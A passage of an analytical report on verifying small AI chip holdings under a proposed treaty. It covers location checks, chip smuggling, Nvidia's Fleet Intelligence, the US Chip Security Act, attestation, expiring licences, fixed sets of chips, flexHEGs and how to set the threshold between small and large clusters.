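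A visit probably provides the most dependable extra information. Moving chips to one place empties the places they came from, so if someone had taken the chips from all twenty laboratories, an inspector would need to visit only one to find out. If only five had been emptied, visiting five of the twenty at random would give the inspector about an 81% chance of reaching at least one of them. The inspector could send each chip a challenge on the spot to make sure the equipment was not a dummy.

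This works only if the verifier knows roughly where to look. In a country with 20,000 small holdings, 1,000 random visits would have about a 23% chance of reaching at least one of the five. A combined regime could use the register to narrow the search. For each area within which location checks can't tell sites apart, officials would add up the registered chips and concentrate visits where the total would be enough for a dangerous cluster. Chips brought in from another city would fail the location check, so inspectors would only need to look for clusters built from chips registered in the same city. The export-control proposals don't need this step because they treat a smuggled chip as a violation whether it ends up alone or with a thousand others.

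### Smuggling, and what it costs to detect

Past smuggling gives some idea of what happens to dispersed chips when nobody tracks them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) gives an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which is within the range that Scher and colleagues thought likely. Tavenner also interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about *Tracking AI Chips*, a report he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the report in October 2026.

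Estimates of chip smuggling are uncertain because researchers have to judge how much of it is undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum. Feldgoise notes that the total depends heavily on whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%.

The schemes exploit the way companies sell chips. One chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and Tavenner quotes Feldgoise as saying that each transaction is an opportunity to divert it. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes to China, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000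 chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Someone assembling a secret cluster under a treaty could use the same routes, and a register based on sales records would list most of the diverted chips at the address of the last honest buyer.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assessed whether physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based geolocation met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security. They then compared the two methods that met the criteria in more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based geolocation in any scenario.

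This is good evidence for using remote checks on small holdings, where visits would cost the most per chip. But a method can find more diverted chips per dollar and still miss most of the smuggling. According to Tavenner, Feldgoise acknowledges that delay-based checks have serious limitations. He also thinks nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The simulations count chips diverted from where they should be, which is the right measure for export controls. They do not test whether either method would notice chips gathered within the same city, and inspections would surely do better at that. CSET wants to keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

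In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for following up on chips that respond slowly or not at all. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. An international inspectorate with thousands of such chips to investigate could easily have the same problem.

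### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does a version of the check. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story published that December, describes an optional program that customers install to monitor their chips. The program uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate location about as well as other internet services can. An official told Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in.

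The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. Nvidia says a program on the customer's server collects readings on power, temperature, memory, network equipment and NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring chips. Each chip also signs measurements of its configuration, and a service run by Nvidia compares them with the expected values, daily or on request. This attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Customers with Hopper chips, such as the H100, get only the monitoring.

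The network and NVLink readings are close to what a verifier would want for detecting small holdings that have been joined into one cluster. However, Nvidia describes signatures only for the chip's configuration, so an owner could falsify the other readings, just as they could falsify the telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari used.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due to appear before Congress the next day, and cites Bloomberg's view that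 the plan departs from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-centre chips at the time of the announcement. That is enough to show that companies can run such software routinely at scale, but it is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The new rule also applies to the wrong holders for a combined regime, because it covers neoclouds but not a laboratory that bought eight chips from a reseller. Neoclouds generally have far more than 16 H100-equivalents, so their chips would be at declared sites under inspection.

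Who runs the servers also matters. The Star reports that China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning about possible backdoors after American politicians called for location checks. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors and has published the code of the program that customers install. Outsiders can therefore check what that program collects, but not what happens inside the chip or on Nvidia's servers. China would be unlikely to accept an American company's private service as the authority on where Chinese laboratories keep their chips. A treaty would need servers and software that both sides had examined, and chips from Chinese manufacturers would need similar functions.

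### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of verification for exported chips. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" has been broad from the start. The Senate version of May 2025 included physical mechanisms as well as hardware, firmware and software.

The central requirement has changed more. A version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published in August required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June requires one that enables "reliable verification" of whether a product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The newer wording is looser, since an audit that found an empty rack could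 establish that something was wrong without showing where the chips had gone.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill lists about four acceptable mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits and delay-based checks, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could remove evidence before the inspectors came. The objection is sound and matters even more for chips that have been gathered in one place, because an owner with advance warning could return them to their registered addresses for the inspection.

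The bill has wide political support. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a committee vote of 42 to 0 in favour. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, came out against it in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

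Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's announcement later that month makes it more believable. A company can hardly require its customers to use a location-verification tool if no such tool is feasible. The association has a stronger case that the technology is "untested", at least against determined opponents. Customers who want to monitor their own chips have no reason to attack the software, so its use on 100,000 chips is little evidence of how it would withstand a smuggler, let alone a government.

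In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. In November, MIT Technology Review had listed it as one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report of 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip measures for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three bills, and that the final text was due within days. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises the use of the defence bill for leaving too little room to debate the Chip Security Act.

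If the law passes, its usefulness as a foundation for a combined regime will depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Delay-based checks would create landmarks, registered keys and experience with failed replies, all of which a treaty could build on. Company certifications or occasional audits would create much less. Whatever the mechanism, the requirement covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. China would presumably want chips that stay in the United States to be checked too before it accepted similar checks on its own.

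## Attestation, expiring licences and chips that lack them

A location check proves little more than that a particular chip answered a message in time. The chip could use the same kind of key to sign statements about its software, connections or past work. Some of these statements would give a verifier much better evidence about a small holding of chips than its approximate position would.

### What a chip can prove about itself

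In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, software or state, which a remote party can check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual commercial form, in which the hardware computes a short string, called a measurement, from the software as it loads, and signs it. Any change to the software changes the measurement. A chain of certificates links the signature to the manufacturer, so the remote party can confirm that the signature came from genuine hardware and then compare the measurement with the expected one.

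A treaty might ask a chip to sign four different claims:

1. Identity: which chip it is.
2. Software: what program it is running.
3. Connections: which other chips it can exchange data with.
4. Work: what it has computed.

Recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity using a key that Nvidia fuses into each one at the factory. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a remote party can verify that a Hopper chip is genuine and in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data and programs from the company that owns the machine. Hopper hardware supports attestation, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service doesn't offer it for Hopper. Nvidia introduced the feature commercially with Hopper, so the A100 and older chips lack it.

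Claims about software are less useful for a treaty than they sound. Confidential computing was developed for cloud customers who did not trust the machine's owner. Under a treaty, the owner is the suspect and has private physical access to the machine. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The owner can also turn confidential computing off, so a laboratory could truthfully attest to running a harmless chatbot on Monday and then train a forbidden model for the rest of the week.

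Evidence about connections between chips has improved recently. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, confidential computing can cover work shared between several AI chips, and the chips encrypt the fast links between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, still reported that confidential computing could not cover such work. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines a Blackwell server whose operator can divide the chips into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. A customer can verify that the chips are in the right mode and that the links work, but gets no signed evidence of the routing tables, which determine which chips can reach one another, or of the program that sets them. The operator, who might be the party cheating on a treaty, controls both the tables and the program.

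No current chip can produce a trustworthy record of all its work. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations and for traffic to other chips, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Petrie and Aarne describe a partial substitute from two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. The processors use built-in keys to sign a record of the software at the start of a session, then of any code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can confirm how a developer trained a particular model.

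That helps a developer prove what a run contained, but a treaty requires proof that no other run took place. To provide it, the owner would have to account for all of the chip's time, including idle time.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working, and it lapses unless an authority renews it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, compares it to the product licences that unlock commercial software. The licence has to expire because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner could block a signal telling the chip to stop. If the owner blocked a renewal instead, the chip would stop working when its licence lapsed.

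*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into each future chip. Ansari sets out how they would work:

1. A block generates a random number, which goes to the licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains the number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip and tops up a usage allowance.
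4. Computation uses up the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block shuts off an essential piece of circuitry.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat a great many of these blocks to keep the chip running.

A version in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, would be much quicker to introduce and could work on existing chips. It would also be easier to break, because one successful attack could remove the whole restriction. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the manufacturer's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed.

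The length of a licence determines how much a cheat can do with chips that have stopped reporting. With 90-day licences, someone who hid 130 freshly licensed H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before the licences expired. With 30-day licences it would take 390 chips, and with weekly ones about 1,700. Shorter licences are safer, but they make honest owners more dependent on the authority, and an outage there could stop every laboratory's work. One design reduces this risk by slowing an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping it, so a thousand unlicensed H100s would be about as useful as ten licensed ones.

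Licences would solve much of the problem of chips that don't report, but they would do less about chips that keep reporting. In the example of twenty laboratories whose 200 chips end up in one warehouse, the authority would have no reason to refuse renewal, so it would keep licensing chips in an illegal cluster.

### The fixed set

A fixed set is a group of chips with fast links only to each other. Ansari traces the idea to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which raised the possibility of limiting traffic outside an authorised group to less than 1 GB/s.

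If each laboratory's ten chips formed a fixed set, the warehouse would contain twenty separate groups of ten. Each group would need more than three years for a forbidden run that all 200 chips together could finish in 58 days, so the verifier would no longer have to know whether the chips were in one room or twenty.

A fixed set is also useful at a declared site, but inspectors there can examine the cables and fit slower ones. Nobody regularly visits a small holding, so the chips have to enforce the limit themselves. The method also works better for small holdings, because groups at a large site have to be big enough to run large models, and one group of that size could finish a forbidden training run on its own within months.

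Petrie and Aarne describe a way to enforce such groups with encryption, using a secure processor attached to each AI chip:

1. The owner declares which chips are to exchange data.
2. Each secure processor asks an outside authority for permission and receives a signed approval with the partners' public keys.
3. Each processor creates a random session key, encrypts it so that only the approved partners can read it, and sends it to them.
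4. The partners use the session key to decrypt the data that follows. To any other chip the data are meaningless.

The authority would learn the size of every cluster before it started work. Someone who wanted to combine twenty groups of ten would have to request a group of 200, well above the dividing line. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which each processor looks up the keys in a local table, but that version would lose this advantage.

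Encryption alone is not enough, because chips also have to send results to ordinary computers, which could pass them to another group. Petrie and colleagues therefore say that a verifier must also confirm that total traffic out of a small cluster is too low for it to take part in a larger one.

The 1 GB/s limit looks far too high for this purpose. Ordinary training in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype needed only one to three times that rate, and DiLoCo stayed well below the limit. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and quotes a warning from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that the long-term usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable". A much lower limit could still work for a laboratory that only runs finished models. At the rate Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed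 for inference, ten chips would send out about 200 kB/s. The laboratory would need an exception for loading new models, which a cheat would try to exploit.

No chip on the market enforces a fixed set of chips. Blackwell's protected groups of up to eight chips come closest, but their boundaries depend on routing tables that the chips cannot attest to. Ansari rates on-chip restrictions as speculative, the lowest of four grades, and rates limits imposed by outside equipment as achievable in the near term.

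### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne and Petrie's scheme relies on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which are enclosed secure processors. These would combine attestation, licences and fixed sets in one device. In the strongest design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the secure processor, called a guarantee processor.

To measure the size of a training run, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. The next processor would add its own share, so the final receipts would give the total for the finished model. A rule on the device could block any operation that took the total above a limit such as 10^24 FLOP. A verifier could learn that the run was below the limit without learning its exact size. A cheat might still disguise the results of earlier computation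 as training data, and this problem is unsolved.

The rules could be updated. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months or so, and that a group of states might have to approve each update. They also propose a minimal set of rules that would always allow some uses, so that whoever issues licences could not shut down everything. One such rule would let any sufficiently small cluster run anything, provided the devices could confirm its size and its limited outside traffic, so the chips themselves would apply something very close to a dividing line between small and large clusters.

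Under that rule, a small laboratory would not have to prove anything about its research. The verifier would need only evidence about connections, which is far simpler to produce than a full account of the chip's work.

The enclosure is the hardest part. It might contain a fine mesh of conductors. Drilling through the mesh would change an electrical measurement, and the device would then erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. The enclosure would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne found only four products on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for cryptographic devices. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could. They don't know how much it would cost per device, which matters because a cheat who wanted to free 200 chips from their fixed sets might have to open 200 enclosures, or only 25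 if each held a server with eight chips.

Progress on flexHEGs has been slow. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article on a forecasting blog, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but that none is now active. It attributes this to high costs and weak commercial incentives, though it mentions two start-ups working on tamper protection. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

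### How long better chips would take

The estimate of two to five years that MIRI cites comes from Aarne, Fist and Withers, who distinguish three settings by how hard people will try to defeat the protection. The estimate is for an ideal solution in the middle setting, called covert, where states may tamper with chips but fear getting caught. Weaker versions could be ready within months. The covert setting probably fits most small holdings under a treaty, because a state that openly broke open its chips would reveal its intentions.

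The treaty notes that accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* return to this figure more than a year later. MIRI knew of no significant progress since, so it counts two to five years from the date of the notes. It is more optimistic about installation, and thinks refitting old chips would take one to two years if somebody was already tracking them. Scher and Thiergart had earlier estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

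| Estimate | What it covers | Development | Reaching chips in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Protection against covert tampering, fitted to old chips | 2–5 years | 1–2 years | 3–7 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Secure processors built into new chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Ansari | Metering and enforcement on the chip | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
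| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Devices that show signs of tampering, fitted to old chips | – | – | 3–8 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Devices that resist open attack by states | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |

Most of these estimates derive from the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Ansari takes both stages from Aarne, Fist and Withers. The blog article starts from their figures and subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, an adjustment it describes as very uncertain. Its estimates run from early 2026 and assume generous funding and cooperative manufacturers, neither of which exists yet. It also notes that capable AI systems might speed up the engineering.

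What chips can report has improved since MIRI's assessment. Blackwell extends confidential computing to several chips at once, and Fleet Intelligence shows that attestation can run routinely on a large scale. But neither does much to improve resistance to tampering, which CNAS identified as the main technical problem.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long new chips take to displace old ones has a different weakness. It measures when an old generation stops being useful for frontier development, but under a fixed limit on training, that doesn't make the old chips harmless. An H100 will contribute as much to a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2035 as it does now, and better algorithms could make that run more dangerous. The estimate is also based on how quickly Nvidia's total installed computing power has grown, and a treaty that reduced demand for new chips would slow the replacement of old ones. A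 combined regime therefore can't rely on old chips becoming obsolete.

### What to do with the chips that already exist

Aarne and Petrie recommend first taking a census of existing chips, using manufacturers' records and any government registries, then recalling some of them to add the new protections. They would register even fairly weak data-centre chips, because a registry costs little and would let states extend oversight later if those chips proved more dangerous than expected. Inspectors would visit some registered chips at random to check that the owner still had them and had not added them to a large cluster.

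They expect the census to find the great majority of chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in large data centres and already keep records for export controls. They accept that it would miss some, especially if governments helped companies falsify the records. They aim to reduce the missing computing power until it is comparable to that of other marginal sources, such as gaming hardware.

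The quickest way to refit an old chip is a firmware update, but the manufacturer has to sign it, and it can be no more secure than the chip it runs on. Petrie and Aarne's most promising hardware option is to replace the network card, which carries data between a server and the rest of the data centre. Amazon already makes its own cards for some Nvidia systems. A secure card could limit the data leaving a server without changing the fast links inside, so a server with eight chips would become something like a fixed set. However, an owner can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, unless a good enclosure surrounds both.

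Baker and colleagues similarly think devices outside the chip are the best way to adapt old hardware, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment next to the chip. If states instead relied on security features inside the chips, they might have to replace any insecure chips.

In a combined regime, the declared sites would be a convenient place to refit old chips. MIRI's draft already lists refitted mechanisms and remote deactivation among the tools for such sites. A laboratory could send its chips to one, use them remotely while engineers fitted the new parts, and then get them back. If the refitted chips could show tampering but not prevent it, inspectors would still have to visit a sample of the laboratories afterwards to check for broken seals.

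Consumer graphics cards are a harder case than their exemption in most proposals suggests. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful than data-centre chips and may be better value. They would still exempt them, for these reasons:

- Large companies and governments could not use them on a large scale without inspectors or intelligence agencies noticing.
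- There are too few of them for a really large stockpile, and anyone who bought up a substantial share would be conspicuous.
- It would be impractical to recall the cards that people already own, so restricting new ones would do little to stop a determined criminal.

They add that states should try to make the cards less useful for large-scale computing and could ask distributors to document a random sample of sales.

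These arguments work well for a regime focused on the most advanced models. Aarne and Petrie say that governing the moving frontier would be enough, because those with the most computing power will stay ahead and can use it for defence. MIRI rejects that approach and wants a fixed limit, under which much smaller stockpiles matter. It estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so 600 to 2,000 ordinary gaming machines would match the 200 chips in the warehouse. A purchase of that size would hardly stand out in the world market. The main obstacle would be connecting the cards well enough to train one model, which becomes easier as training over slow links improves.

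### Dividing chips by what they can attest

If the danger of a small holding depends so much on whether its chips can reliably attest to their connections and work, states could drop the size threshold and allow chips that can do so anywhere, in any number. All other chips would have to be at inspected sites. Aarne and Petrie briefly mention this second half of the rule, suggesting that states might confine chips without flexHEGs to well-regulated data centres. Similarly, under MIRI's draft, chips inside declared sites have to stay off if nobody can verify their use.

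Under a threshold of 16 chips, a university laboratory with ten H100s could keep them on site, subject to location checks. The laboratory could prove the chips' identity, but not that they weren't working with 190 others across town. Under the capability rule, the university would have to send them to a shared site until someone refitted them. That would be a real burden, since the ten chips alone would need more than three years to complete a forbidden run, and the university might reasonably object to being under suspicion. But the rule would stop anyone from assembling a cluster out of such small holdings, which the size threshold alone does not.

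If the ten chips were A100s, the owner could not comply with the rule for small holdings, because A100s lack the attestation features that a secure location check would use. A regime based on size therefore also needs to test whether chips in holdings below the threshold have these features. Small holdings that fail the test could move to a shared site or, if there are few of them in the area, stay where they are and receive occasional visits.

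A company with a thousand new Blackwell chips would face inspection under the size threshold. It would also face inspection under the capability rule today, because the chips cannot attest to their routing or account for all their work. If the chips carried finished flexHEGs, the size threshold would still require inspection, but the capability rule would let the company keep them in an undisclosed building with no inspectors. This would be especially attractive for military sites, and Aarne and Petrie imagine data centres with no outside connection that release only signed statements of compliance.

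If the protection failed, a thousand chips at least as fast as the H100 could finish a forbidden run in twelve days or less, long before a quarterly firmware update repaired the flaw. The failure would probably affect all of them at once because they would share a design. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in existing security features that an attacker can exploit without opening the hardware. If the same flaw appeared in the laboratory's ten chips, the verifier would have years to respond, unless someone had connected them to other chips.

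Above the line, capability is a poor replacement for size, at least until flexHEGs have survived years of serious attack. Aarne and Petrie would not treat the first enclosures as tamper-proof and want random inspections of the chips inside them. Below the line, capability is the better test, and the most important thing for a chip to prove is that it cannot exchange data quickly with chips outside its own small group.

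## Where the line between large and small clusters should sit

How many chips an owner may keep outside inspected sites depends mainly on how much training the treaty forbids and how long a secret run could plausibly last. Memory also matters, and MIRI's draft now counts it, but processing speed is the measure directly tied to a limit on operations.

### From a training limit to a number of chips

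The time that a cluster needs for a training run is:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × utilisation)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of their top speed that they achieve in practice. An H100's top speed is 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Half of the 8-bit speed is about 990 trillion operations per second for each chip, or about 1.6 × 10^16 for 16 chips.

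At that rate, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require reporting, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where its ban begins. Scher and colleagues accept that people could secretly pass the reporting threshold in a week, because models of that size have so far appeared innocuous. They want to make the banned runs impractical. MIRI adds in its explanation of the training limits that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected.

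The same formula gives a line for any other limit:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × time)

| Training limit | Line for a two-year run | One year | Six months | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 32 | 64 | 130 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 13,000 |

The two higher limits have both been used in regulation. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government at 10^26. Neither rule bans training at those levels, but a treaty that did could leave 160 or 1,600 chips uninspected, respectively, by the same reasoning that gives MIRI its figure of 16.

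The line can be higher if negotiators assume shorter training runs. If they thought that no secret project could last more than six months, they could allow 64 chips under a limit of 10^24. Companies don't normally train one model for two years, partly because methods keep improving. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Someone with 16 H100s could then wait almost nine months, train for eleven, and finish more than four months ahead of someone who started at once. If the treaty stops research on algorithms, as it is supposed to, there is no reason to wait, and a patient cheat might well train for two years.

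The calculation also depends on the number format. The draft defines an H100-equivalent by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that supports 4-bit numbers may therefore do twice as many operations at 4 bits as at 8 bits and still count as the same number of H100-equivalents. If developers learned to train a whole model at 4 bits, 16 H100-equivalents of such chips could reach 10^24 operations in one year.

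A bigger gap in the case for 16 is that Scher and colleagues compare the line with their limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not with their limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 73 days. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that states can't stop people from using these models, but think states can prevent large modifications. A laboratory just below the line could make such a modification in less than three months. For this to take two years, the line would have to be 1.6 H100-equivalents, which would mean inspecting almost every owner of two chips, and no inspectorate could do that. Keeping the laboratory's chips from communicating with others wouldn't help either, because the whole run would fit on the chips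 it already has.

### What inspectors can find

Size also affects whether anyone can find an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They consider it unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 are to find, and think the task may start to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain why smaller clusters are much harder to detect, focusing mostly on cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove the heat. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building this small with an array of them looks unusual from above. A facility with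 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 100 H100s. In an electricity company's records, a 0.1-megawatt site is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A cluster of 16 H100s would use less than a fifth as much.

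The figure of 10,000 is less certain than it looks, because it rests largely on a single program by Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody can rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

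Sales records help estimate the maximum number of chips that could be hidden. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, although it identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million H100s could still complete a forbidden run in 17 minutes.

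Detection will also get harder as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing speed per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After five years at that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about one megawatt instead of ten, and would be about as hard to spot as 1,000 are now. This matters less if states track every new chip from the factory, since hidden clusters would then contain mostly old, inefficient chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that with such tracking, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins.

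Inspectors can't reliably find clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips, and MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". But raising the line to 10,000 would not make the smaller clusters less dangerous. An undeclared cluster of 5,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half days, and so could one that the treaty exempted from inspection. A low line at least obliges honest owners to declare their clusters, and it gives the police a reason to act when a sales record or a former employee leads them to a cluster of 200. Scher and colleagues rely on such methods for small clusters, along with mandatory reporting and interviews with technicians who build data centres.

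A better argument against setting the line below 16 is that smaller clusters are harder to detect. Each reduction adds many owners to the search but takes little computing power away from potential cheats. Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower thresholds become increasingly infeasible.

### Who would be above the line

A line of 16 would affect few private individuals, and Scher and colleagues note that a few old games consoles would not exceed it. It might affect organisations with many ordinary computers. MIRI's comparison of H100s with consumer PCs equates 16 H100s with 48 to 160 PCs, and a university computer room or a large gaming café could have that many. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that was not made for AI but works well for it, so whether the café's PCs count would depend on an annex that nobody has written.

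The line would affect universities more. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a department could keep two servers but would lose physical control of all its chips if it bought a third. The effect would depend on how the department works. American researchers already use shared machines remotely through a national pilot programme, whose total capacity CSET estimates at about 5,000 H100s. Those machines are in federal laboratories and other large computing centres, which could admit inspectors without much change for users. A group that experiments with the hardware, or a hospital that doesn't want patient records to leave its building, would have more reason to object.

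Companies buying current equipment would often exceed a line of 16 with a single purchase, because some of the newest chips are sold only in larger units. Scher and colleagues list one such unit, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 linked chips, as an example of a cluster that would need inspection.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on a new export rule, put the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders below about 1,700 advanced chips, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The administration wanted its rule to look undemanding, and a buyer can place several orders, so it may hold more chips than any one order shows. Still, if most orders are below 1,700 chips, a line there would exempt most institutions, while a line at 16 would affect a great many of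 them.

A low line also creates more work for inspectors. The 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts are comparable in number to the roughly 700 facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors, and many of them contain few AI chips. A line of 100 could also bring in some of the 10,000 to 30,000 smaller data centres. MIRI would require owners of small clusters to move their chips into shared buildings, which keeps the number of sites manageable but inconveniences the owners.

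*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that thresholds on training let regulators concentrate on potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies and academics. It recommends treating a threshold as a filter that leads to closer examination. A line at 1,700 fits this description well because it would catch fairly few organisations. A line at 16 works more like a general rule that exempts very small owners.

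### How better algorithms shrink the line

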